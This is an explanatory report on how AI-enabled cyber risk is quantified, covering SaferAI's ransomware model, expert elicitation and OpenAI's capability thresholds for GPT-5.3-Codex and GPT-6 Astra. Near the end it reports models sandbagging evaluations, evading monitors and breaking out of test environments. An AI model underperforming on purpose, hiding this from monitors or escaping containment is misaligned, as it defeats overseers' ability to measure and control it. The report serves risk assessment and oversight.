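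Experts can easily forget that the chance of success at each step should assume the earlier steps succeeded, and this mistake lowers the estimate for the whole attack. Suppose half of all companies are careless, giving an attacker a 90% chance at each of two steps, and the other half are careful, giving a 30% chance at each. The average chance at each step is 60%, and multiplying the averages gives 36%. The true chance of completing both steps is 45%. An attacker who gets past the first step is probably inside a careless company, so the chance at the second step rises to 75%. Benchmark scores can account for differences in what the attacker's model can do, but they don't measure how careful the victim is.

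### Where do the starting numbers come from?

The team estimated the number of gangs by starting with a larger group and narrowing it in steps. It assumed that about 700 groups and individuals rent ransomware from operators, and that roughly 200 of them are gangs of about ten people. It then estimated that 40% of those gangs attack companies of the right size, that 40% of those both copy and encrypt data, and that 29% of those break in through a software flaw. This gives about nine gangs, which the team rounded to ten, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. The calculation treats the fractions as independent, although a gang's choice of victim may well affect how it breaks in.

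The team estimated the number of attempts per year in three ways. A ten-person gang has enough labour for about 150. An estimate based on known successes gave 350, and a gang that needs one ransom payment a month to stay motivated would have to make 400. The team settled on 200, giving most weight to the labour estimate.

The two higher figures assume that about 10% of attempts succeed technically, but the team later calculated 6.4%. At that rate, the two figures would be about 550 and 625, above the team's upper limit of 500. Labour may still be the real constraint, but in that case the gang in the model would collect only about four ransoms a year, well short of one a month.

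The starting figures can be partly checked against estimates of ransom payments. They imply that each gang collects about $2.1 million in ransoms a year, or roughly $600 million in total if 3,000 people work in this business, as the team assumes. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimated total ransom payments at $813 million for 2024. The totals agree reasonably well for such rough inputs, though an overestimate in one input could be offsetting an underestimate in another. The check also covers only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the damage in the model. The rest is the cost of recovery, which the team took from a survey of security managers.

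### From a benchmark score to a task

As in the pilot, the experts consider a few levels of AI, each defined by the hardest task a model can solve. The team must then work out which level a real model has reached. It can order Cybench's tasks by first solve time. Its other benchmark, BountyBench, contains real flaws for which companies had offered rewards, and nobody had ranked them by difficulty.

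The team had language models rank 47 BountyBench tasks by difficulty, using only the hardest version of each, in which the model being tested has to find the flaw itself. The models ranked the tasks in four ways, such as by estimating how long a human would need or by repeatedly removing the easiest task left. The team then combined the four lists and compared part of the result with a cybersecurity expert's ranking.

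The best published result came from OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, running the model o3. It solved five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. The team added these ranks to get 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and those from 1 to 15 add up to 120, so the team placed the model at task 14.

The model had solved only two of the 14 easiest tasks and three much harder ones, but experts who estimate the risk at that level assume that it can solve all 14. As with Cybench, a single cut-off describes such a model poorly. A model that solved only the hardest task, number 47, would get credit for the nine easiest tasks but not for the one it solved. The Codex result also counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, which overstates the model's reliability.

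The human experts had not made estimates for task 14, so the team used the hardest lower-ranked task that the experts had assessed, a flaw in the chat program LibreChat. The team places that task at rank 13 in its explanation but at rank 16 in its table of selected tasks. The full list contains different LibreChat flaws at both ranks, so the team may have confused them. If 16 is right, the model had not reached the LibreChat level, and the team should have used a much easier task at rank 3. The human experts' estimate for the AI of 2025 would then probably be too high.

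### Nine experts and fifty questions

For the small-company ransomware scenario, SaferAI ran a Delphi study with human experts. Nine of the 43 it approached took part. For each of the 50 combinations of ten factors and five levels of AI, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. As in the pilot, they revised their answers after a discussion, this time led by experienced forecasters. To save effort, the team didn't ask about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success.

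This was a considerable improvement on the pilot's single percentages, but it asked a lot of the experts, who had to answer 50 questions with four numbers and a written reason for each. One expert apparently overlooked the no-AI baseline and gave a figure one-third as large. Another gave the same answer for one factor at every level of AI.

The team also tested whether experts were less confident when they disagreed with the group, as they arguably should be. For each expert, the team calculated the rank correlation between the width of their ranges and their distance from the group average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the others, while one hardly did. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong and a confident outlier right.

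Experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the cost of recovery, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a count has no upper limit. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the tasks got harder.

### What the experts argued about

Several experts thought that the main barrier to new gangs was not technical. LockBit, once the largest ransomware operator, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims are more likely to pay a gang whose name they know. Others replied that newcomers could use old, freely available ransomware code, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. Existing gangs could also switch to this kind of attack. Such switching seems important because the model counts only ten of about 200 gangs of the right size, so even a small shift would multiply the figure.

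Some experts thought each gang was likely to make more attempts, because finding flaws and writing code to exploit them takes the most time, and AI can speed up both. The doubts were about whether a gang would want many more victims, since the extra attacks might draw police attention.

The experts expected a model that can solve only easy BountyBench tasks to give an attacker little help with getting in, with a sudden jump once a model can solve harder ones. The harder tasks involve exploiting the kinds of flaws that let intruders in, so some experts put the chance of getting in close to 100% with a model that can solve them.

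Experts had more doubts about the steps inside the network. Some thought AI would help weaker gangs run their code, but others pointed out that established gangs already have the skill to do this. Ransomware operators also tend to give the best-defended targets to their most capable partners, so helping weaker gangs could raise the average success rate without increasing harm as much.

Gaining administrator rights depends heavily on how the victim has set up its systems. If the usual weaknesses aren't there, knowing the usual techniques better won't help, though being able to discover new flaws might. Estimates for spreading to other machines varied widely. Skill at trial and error, which the harder Cybench tasks require, would help at this stage, but repeated attempts can set off alarms. Some experts thought that once a gang is ready to encrypt files, a very capable model would hardly ever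 fail unless the victim had good backups or strong protection on its machines.

#### Can a good programmer negotiate a ransom?

The experts disagreed strongly about whether AI would persuade more victims to pay. Neither benchmark tests negotiation. One argument was that earlier models learned most of their skills from the same broad training on text, so a model good at programming tended to write well too. Newer models get more of their ability from extra training on mathematics and programming problems, so they may improve at those without becoming more persuasive.

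Other experts thought that AI could find the most damaging files to threaten a victim with, and help gangs whose members write poor English. But many companies follow a fixed policy on whether to pay, and law enforcement agencies have professional negotiators. Experts also noted that gangs already base their ransom demands on what a company can afford, and that asking for more may put it out of business. However, a gang willing to threaten hospital patients might extract far more.

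This disagreement has a fairly small effect on the total. In the baseline, 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000, which adds $165,000 to the expected damage of each successful attack. Recovery adds another $650,000 whether or not the victim pays. If AI doubled the share of victims who pay, the damage per attack would rise by only about 20%. The gangs' income would double, which could attract more attackers, but the formula does not include this effect.

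### From nine opinions to one distribution

The team used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Averaging the experts' best guesses and multiplying the averages would have hidden how uncertain the experts were. It would also have given the wrong answer when one expert's estimates were high throughout and another's low, as with careless and careful companies.

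In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. After many runs, the results form a distribution that reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the differences between experts.

To draw values, the computer needs a curve for each estimate. For quantities, the team used the PERT distribution, whose mean depends on its lowest value a, its most likely value m and its highest value b:

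mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If a gang most likely makes 200 attempts, and certainly between 100 and 900, the expected number is 300, because the long upper end of the range pulls the mean well above 200. For probabilities, the team used beta distributions, which always stay between 0 and 100%.

The team represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which, with a probability distribution for each quantity. Anyone who disagrees with one estimate can change it and recalculate the rest. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, also uses Bayesian networks, with the aim of helping decision-makers set limits on risk.

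Simulation can give a very different result from simple multiplication. In the small-company scenario, multiplying the most likely value of each step for the AI of 2025 gives an 11% chance of a successful attack, while the most likely chance in the simulation is 1.6%. Including the 34% chance of a ransom payment lowers the product to 3.7%, which is still more than twice the simulation's figure. The simulation gives a lower figure because, with so many uncertain steps, most runs contain at least one low value that pulls down the whole product.

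The mean has the opposite weakness, because a few very high values can dominate it. If eight experts put the annual harm at $200 million and the ninth at $5 billion, the mean is about $730 million, a figure none of them gave. Something similar happened with the human experts' estimates, where more than three-quarters of the simulated results fell below the mean.

### Simulated experts

The human experts needed weeks for one scenario, so the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to estimate the effects of AI in all nine. It played five characters, including a network defender, a malware analyst and an AI security researcher. A human expert checked its answers for implausible values. Only one of the nine scenarios has human estimates of AI's effect to compare with the model's.

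In the small-company scenario, which has estimates from both human and simulated experts, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. Multiplication compounds such differences, so if two quantities are each 70% too low, their product is less than a tenth of what it should be. The increases in total risk based on the human experts' estimates were in some cases more than ten times as large as those based on the simulated experts' estimates.

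The close match on probabilities is also less impressive than it looks. Both groups saw the baseline figures, many of which were already high, so a panel that changed them only slightly couldn't have ended up very far from the humans. The estimates of quantities had no such limit.

The low quantity estimates may partly reflect how the team described the characters. It told the network defender to estimate attackers' abilities conservatively and described another character as risk-averse. But some of Lorenz and Fritz's simulated panels gave higher estimates than the humans, so a fixed correction for caution would not work in general.

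The simulated experts sometimes expected less help from a model that could solve a harder task, although the instructions said that it could also solve all the easier ones. This is illogical, since an attacker could always ignore the extra ability. The team suggests that the harder task may have seemed less relevant to the step in question. The humans' estimates rose more steadily with difficulty, but the humans saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give higher figures for harder ones.

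### What the nine models found

For the small-company scenario, the simulated experts' estimates of annual harm were as follows:

| Level of AI | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available in October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Able to solve both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

At the 2025 level, the high estimate is about 200 times the low one. The gap between the two levels is much smaller than the gap between the high and low estimates within either, so the model supports the claim that more capable AI means more harm much better than it supports any particular dollar figure. The most likely figure of $103 million isn't comparable to the $102 million baseline, because the baseline comes from simple multiplication rather than the simulation.

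2025 AI raised the average harm above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for phishing, where the simulated experts cited AI's ability to write personalised emails and gather information about victims. The models' totals were again higher for AI able to solve both benchmarks.

Average harm fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The team attributed this partly to the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline. Such ranges lower the mean even if the best guess stays the same. For the gang that most likely makes 200 attempts, replacing the range of 100 to 900 with one of 150 to 250 reduces the mean from 300 to 200. The simulated experts also argued that a clumsy AI tool could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but the change in ranges can lower the mean without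 any effect from AI, so the fall is poor evidence that AI would have made attackers less effective.

The team also calculated how much each factor contributed to the change. Because the factors multiply, it compared the changes in their logarithms. If AI doubles the number of gangs and quadruples their chance of success, the total rises eightfold, with a third of the change attributed to the first factor and two-thirds to the second. The largest contributor varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The simulated experts thought that the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure would hold attackers back.

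The attacks reported in late 2026 suggest that fear of arrest may limit attempts less than the simulated experts assumed. The NCSC described AI-assisted attackers mainly as faster and more persistent, though they were not necessarily the kinds of attackers in the nine scenarios.

### Can anyone check the estimates?

SaferAI's companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, says there is too little data on harm directly linked to AI to test such a model's predictions against what happens. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and many victims don't disclose attacks. Even a good count of ransomware losses would not show what share AI had caused. The team therefore advises against using its exact figures for decisions, and recommends using them at most to compare risks and judge the direction of change.

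The levels of AI in the study are also out of date, because the best models have since come close to solving all of Cybench. For the factors that depend on Cybench, the level the team called saturated now describes current models better than future ones. The estimates for that level may still be wrong, because the experts were imagining models they had never seen at work.

In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a member of the SaferAI team wrote that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation. Experts had complained that a task they were given was barely related to the step they were estimating. The team plans to add cyber ranges, analysis of what models do during tests, and records of real incidents. Range results should help most in estimating the steps inside a network, where the connection to single tasks is weakest. They would help little in estimating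 how ransom negotiations go or how many gangs there are.

The model also has gaps that better tests wouldn't fix. It assumes that defenders don't respond to AI-assisted attacks with new defences. It treats each step as a complete success or failure, so a gang that copies half of a company's data counts the same as one that never gets in. The nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime, so adding them up would not give a global total.

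Splitting an attack into ATT&CK steps may also miss some of what AI changes. Anthropic matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to ATT&CK categories, but there was no category for the behaviour that set the most dangerous attackers apart, such as letting AI run an entire attack and change course without human help. An AI that runs every step could affect the number of attempts and the success of many steps at once. Experts who consider these factors separately may overlook how the effects combine.

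Another weakness, which the team admits, is that experts find it hard to estimate the likelihood of rare disasters, even though these can account for much of the expected harm. *Threat Modeling*, a list of work by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), includes a July 2026 report on catastrophic attacks on the US power grid. Such an attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for about a week, some 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. SaferAI's largest power-cut scenario affects only a million customers. A mean based on that scenario can't account for the larger attack, however carefully experts estimate the smaller attack's steps.

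### Will attackers use what the models can do?

In early 2025, Lukošiūtė and Swanda argued in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that measuring a model's abilities is only part of assessing risk. An assessor also needs to know whether attackers will adopt the model and how much harm they could then do. In their case study, language models used as cybersecurity assistants complied with most requests but were only moderately accurate. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk moderate because the models gave attackers limited practical advantages. That judgement applies to chatbots of the time, not to the agents that now complete whole attacks, but the argument about adoption applies to both.

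SaferAI's model addresses part of this criticism. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had asked for economic measures and a more realistic treatment of attackers' behaviour, and the model accounts for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the money involved, as well as skill. Swanda also co-wrote SaferAI's report. Lukošiūtė has since co-written a GovAI study of the global damage from cybercrime, which addresses another weak point in such models, the baseline cost.

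The criticism still holds for adoption, however, because the SaferAI team calculates the added risk as if every attacker in a scenario made full use of AI, with no safeguards in the way. The team suggests that later versions could multiply by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. That factor should apply only to the harm that AI adds, because attackers without the model would still attack. If a scenario costs $100 million a year without AI and $300 million with it, and half of the attackers adopt it, the total is about $200 million. Halving the full $300 million would wrongly give $150 million. The share of attackers who adopt AI may also differ between scenarios, so ignoring it can change which risk looks largest.

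Even so, putting numbers on these assumptions lets other people find the mistakes. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* draws a comparison with WASH-1400, a 1975 study of accidents at American nuclear power stations. Critics attacked its estimates, and the US nuclear regulator rejected some of its findings in 1979, but reviewers could examine its data and assumptions one by one. Readers can do the same with SaferAI's report, which gives the two ranks for the LibreChat task and the two success rates behind the number of attempts. The comparison with nuclear power is limited, though, because engineers can test how often a valve fails, and a valve, unlike an attacker, doesn't change its behaviour when defences improve.

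## How do developers and governments decide that a capability threshold has been crossed?

Developers write down what a dangerous level of hacking ability would look like, test new models for signs of it, and have senior staff judge whether a model has reached it. The staff have to use judgement because no test covers everything in the description. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High, the lower of its two levels, although it wasn't sure the model had reached that level. In September it concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the upper level.

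### OpenAI's written thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines both levels by what a model could do outside a test. The aim is to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Level | What the model can do | When OpenAI requires safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating either complete operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and use of operationally relevant vulnerabilities | Before release |
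| Critical | Without human help, develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, critical systems; or, given only a broad goal, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | During development as well |

Neither definition specifies how many systems count as "many" or how much security makes a target "reasonably hardened", so two experts who agree on every test result could still classify a model differently.

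OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each test, it sets an indicative threshold in advance, a score suggesting that a model may have reached the capability level in question. It can follow up with "deep dives", such as having experts try to misuse the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, then weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. The group decides whether the model has crossed the capability threshold and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

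Outsiders have a smaller role. OpenAI promises independent testing only if it thinks a model warrants a closer look and if such testing is "available and feasible". The advisory group can choose whether to ask independent experts for an opinion. The company therefore judges the danger of a model it wants to release, though it publishes enough evidence for others to question its judgment.

OpenAI prepares two reports on a model, one on capabilities and one on safeguards, which it says parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind have instead proposed measuring how much a model lowers the cost of an attack.

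Governments contribute tests and advice. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, run their own tests on models, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company takes feedback from the US government and the European Commission "where appropriate". According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, US agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most capable models. Secret tests are less likely to end up in a model's training data, but independent researchers can't check them.

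### A precautionary High

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating a whole attack, and working consistently. OpenAI matched each skill to a test.

| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Professional-level CTFs | No material difference | No material difference |
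| Consistency | CVE-Bench, real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Complete attacks | 15 cyber-range scenarios | 53% | 80% |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's "canary thresholds" on all three evaluations. OpenAI considers passing them necessary but not sufficient for High capability, because even the ranges have less clutter than a real network and don't represent a hardened, monitored target. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached High, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied the safeguards for that level.

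The scores behind this decision improved unevenly. OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of High on consistency, but the two models were only three points apart on the consistency test. With three attempts at each of 34 tasks, that is about three more successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance. The range scores differ much more, but OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would pass a scenario about 81% of the time. The range scores therefore show that the model could do more at its best, but not that it had become reliable.

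Irregular's results for a near-final version were also evidence against a High classification. The model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks. OpenAI published this result and still classified the model as High. The decision is defensible because a model can meet the definition in either of two ways, and one that fails at long attacks might still automate the discovery of vulnerabilities. But the rule is cautious, since once a model passes OpenAI's three tests, failing a harder outside test isn't enough to rule out a High classification.

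### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI reached its decision on Astra in less than a month. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. By 1 September, when OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026), it believed that the model met the threshold.

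The type of evidence had changed since February. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company had retired its CTFs and CVE-Bench because models had saturated them, scoring too close to the maximum for the results to be informative. OpenAI replaced them with tests such as ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser.

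Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of the answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and successfully exploited that one. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

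The most direct evidence came from tests on current products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 subordinate agents. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the browser's usual protections, so they told Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On a hardened operating system, Astra went from ordinary user rights to full control within 12 hours.

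These results need much less interpretation than a CTF score, because the model did the dangerous thing itself. But OpenAI's definition refers to "many" critical systems, and the expert-led tests covered one browser and one operating system. Irregular's tests add phones and cloud databases, but none of the attacks it saw succeeded against a fully hardened target. The two sets of results may differ because the products differed, or because OpenAI gave the model web access and Irregular did not. OpenAI's staff therefore had to extrapolate from a few successes to "many" systems. AISI's later Zero Energy result supports the alternative condition in OpenAI's definition, that the model attacks a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

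In the same document, OpenAI gives a numerical cut-off for each biology test, and it consulted a survey of 14 outside experts when setting three of the cut-offs for Critical. It describes no such cut-offs for the cyber tests. The cyber decision was closer to an expert judgment on a body of evidence than to a comparison of scores with cut-offs.

### Arguing that a model is not capable enough

Developers have more often had to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous than that it has crossed a threshold. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes what a careful argument for weakness would require. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In a cyber inability case,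 the developer argues that a model could not cause unacceptable harm even without safeguards.

The template's main example is a person with technical skills but no security expertise who wants to attack critical infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model can't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Evaluators can't test that directly, so they use two sets of CTFs as proxies, one on finding vulnerabilities and another on exploiting them. Ideally, they set the threshold by measuring how real apprentices score with only internet search.

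If every model capable of a dangerous task would pass a stand-in test, then a model that fails the test can't do the task, just as someone who can't swim a length of a pool can't swim the English Channel. Passing the test doesn't by itself show that a model can do the task, since someone who can swim a length may still be unable to cross the Channel.

The conclusion depends on several premises:

- The developer has identified the easiest ways in which a model could enable serious harm.
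- A model able to help in those ways would pass the stand-ins.
- The evaluators brought out everything the model can do.
- The model scored below the threshold, and the test was free of serious errors.
- If a new kind of attack appears after release, the developer will notice and respond in time.

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that later versions assign probabilities. If the five premises were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, there would be only a 59% chance that all five were true.

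#### Where experts come in

Experts help choose the attacks to worry about, judge whether the CTFs are good stand-ins for them, estimate how an apprentice would score if nobody has measured it, and decide which kinds of test to run. They face the same inference gap as the experts in SaferAI's pilot, but their task is easier because they only have to agree that a dangerous model would pass the CTFs, which even the pilot's sceptical group B could have accepted. They don't have to estimate how much harm a model that passes would do.

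Goemans and colleagues list ways the safety case could fail, which they call defeaters. Evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks that the model does badly on. Hostile states might have better training data than the evaluators and draw more capability from the same model. Outside review of the tasks and thresholds low enough to leave a margin for error are only partial remedies for these problems.

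#### Weak points since 2024

The template relies on testing the easiest dangerous uses first, on the assumption that a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. But some models' Cybench results don't closely match how hard the tasks are for people, so a model's failure on an easy stand-in task is weaker evidence that it would fail on harder ones than a person's failure would be.

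The stand-ins also test skill, so they can miss the gains in speed and persistence that the NCSC described in late 2026. Goemans and colleagues recognise this limit and call for a framework that also covers larger and more frequent attacks.

The risk that a model deliberately underperforms, known as sandbagging, has also grown. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could do this. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex card reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model sometimes sandbagged on subjects such as biology and chemistry, in some cases while reasoning about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. The Astra card reports that when testers pushed Astra to sandbag, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. Neither finding shows that a model hid its hacking ability, but developers can no longer assume that models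 won't sandbag. The Preparedness Framework accounts for this risk by using a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored.

#### When the case lapses

Developers can no longer argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability based on proxy tests once the model passes them, even if it is harmless. OpenAI had treated failure on any of three tests as a reason to rule out High capability. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI could say only that it "cannot rule out" that level.

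A developer can switch to harder stand-in tests, but these are closer to the dangerous task and so leave less margin. A model that only just fails to break into a hardened browser may succeed next month with a better scaffold. Eventually the developer can no longer argue that the model lacks the capability, and has to argue that safeguards will prevent harm. OpenAI now makes this argument for Astra. Its evidence includes a test in which Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests designed to get around its safety training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not refuse the other 8.5%, so the argument also depends on monitoring.

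A safety case also has to remain valid after release. Goemans and colleagues want the developer to commit to revising the case when circumstances change and to have a procedure for taking the model offline. Developers cannot withdraw an open model once people have copied it, so they need a wider safety margin from the start.

### Tests that saturate within months

GPT-5 scored 27% on one of OpenAI's CTF exercises in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its CTFs. Low scores on CyScenarioBench were also reassuring only briefly. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of its challenges in February 2026, but by September Astra had solved nine of the ten at least once.

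Scores on some of the replacement tests are also close to the maximum. In SRE-Bench, which OpenAI introduced in the Astra card, models must work out what 262 compiled programs do without seeing their source code. Astra solved 99.2% of them with four attempts at each. Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 challenges built almost entirely on flaws that were not publicly known, is more useful for now because Astra solved ten and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one.

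A developer can't use a saturated test to rule out a dangerous level of capability, or to tell how far a model has exceeded it. For a new test, the developer must choose a threshold with little experience of what the scores mean. Expert-led attacks on real products take longer to saturate, but each requires days of skilled supervision, so they cover few targets.

David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his firm's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He thinks evaluators are still "very far away" from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. His company sells AI-based security testing, so he has a commercial reason to criticize the public tests. The expert-led tests of Astra, published after he spoke, come closer to what he wanted. He also complains that models increasingly try to break out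 of the isolated environments where evaluators test them, as OpenAI's did before breaking into Hugging Face. That complaint is harder to answer, and it means that more realistic tests also need stronger containment.

### Acting before there is proof

When a developer can't rule a level out, it can apply the safeguards at once or wait for better evidence. A simple rule compares the expected benefit with the cost. If p is the probability that the model has reached the level, H the harm that safeguards would prevent if it has, and C the cost of the safeguards, then acting early is worthwhile when:

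p × H > C

Suppose that safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the model is dangerous. They are worth adopting if the chance that it is dangerous is more than 2%. If attackers could do most of the same damage with an open model, so that the safeguards would prevent only $100 million of harm, the chance has to be more than 20%. Nobody knows these numbers for a real model, so people who agree about what it can do can still disagree about precautions because they estimate the costs or the preventable harm differently.

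#### The case for precaution

The harm that OpenAI defines as severe is very large, so even a small probability of it justifies acting. Test results are also a lower bound on capability, as OpenAI says. And capability has risen so quickly that when a model is wrongly judged to have crossed a threshold, a later model tends to cross it soon after. In November 2025 OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max very capable but below High, and within ten months it had a model at Critical. OpenAI says the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex took months of work, and it has strengthened them with each launch since. A company that waited for proof would have had to start that work after the dangerous model existed.

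Waiting for proof that a model has crossed a threshold is also riskier if the threshold is too high. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework's first version, argues that the Critical levels are too high because a model could do great damage before reaching them. If so, a developer that acts when it cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold partly corrects for the problem.

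#### The case that it overstates risk

Whether a developer "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold depends on the quality of its tests as well as on the model. A developer with poor tests can rule out very little, so its models may look more dangerous than those of a competitor that tests well. Public statements can also lead readers to mistake a precaution for a finding. On the day OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the "high" threshold for cybersecurity, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "our first model that hits 'high'" in that category, as Fortune (2026) reported.

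Safeguards also hinder defenders, who need the same skills as attackers. OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and it warned that its monitoring might interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security. Safeguards on one company's model prevent less harm once comparable open models exist. The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases an equally capable model without similar protection, but only if this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk and OpenAI publicly discloses the change.

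#### How the two decisions compare

There was little evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous, but the precaution placed a fairly small burden on users. Logged-in users kept access to the model's cyber abilities by default, subject to monitoring, and only those who frequently made high-risk requests had to verify their identity.

The precaution disrupted work more in Astra's case. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the model's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI also paused internal work that didn't meet the new security requirements. But only 25 days passed between the "cannot rule out" assessment and the conclusion that the model was Critical. Waiting for proof would have avoided less than a month of restrictions, and in that time a model that turned out to be Critical would have been running under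 weaker controls.

Precaution is easier to defend if the developer also says what evidence would end it. For example, OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology but says that studies of how much the model helps people in a laboratory may change its conclusion. The equivalent study for cyber would repeat RAND's trial with agents instead of chatbots.
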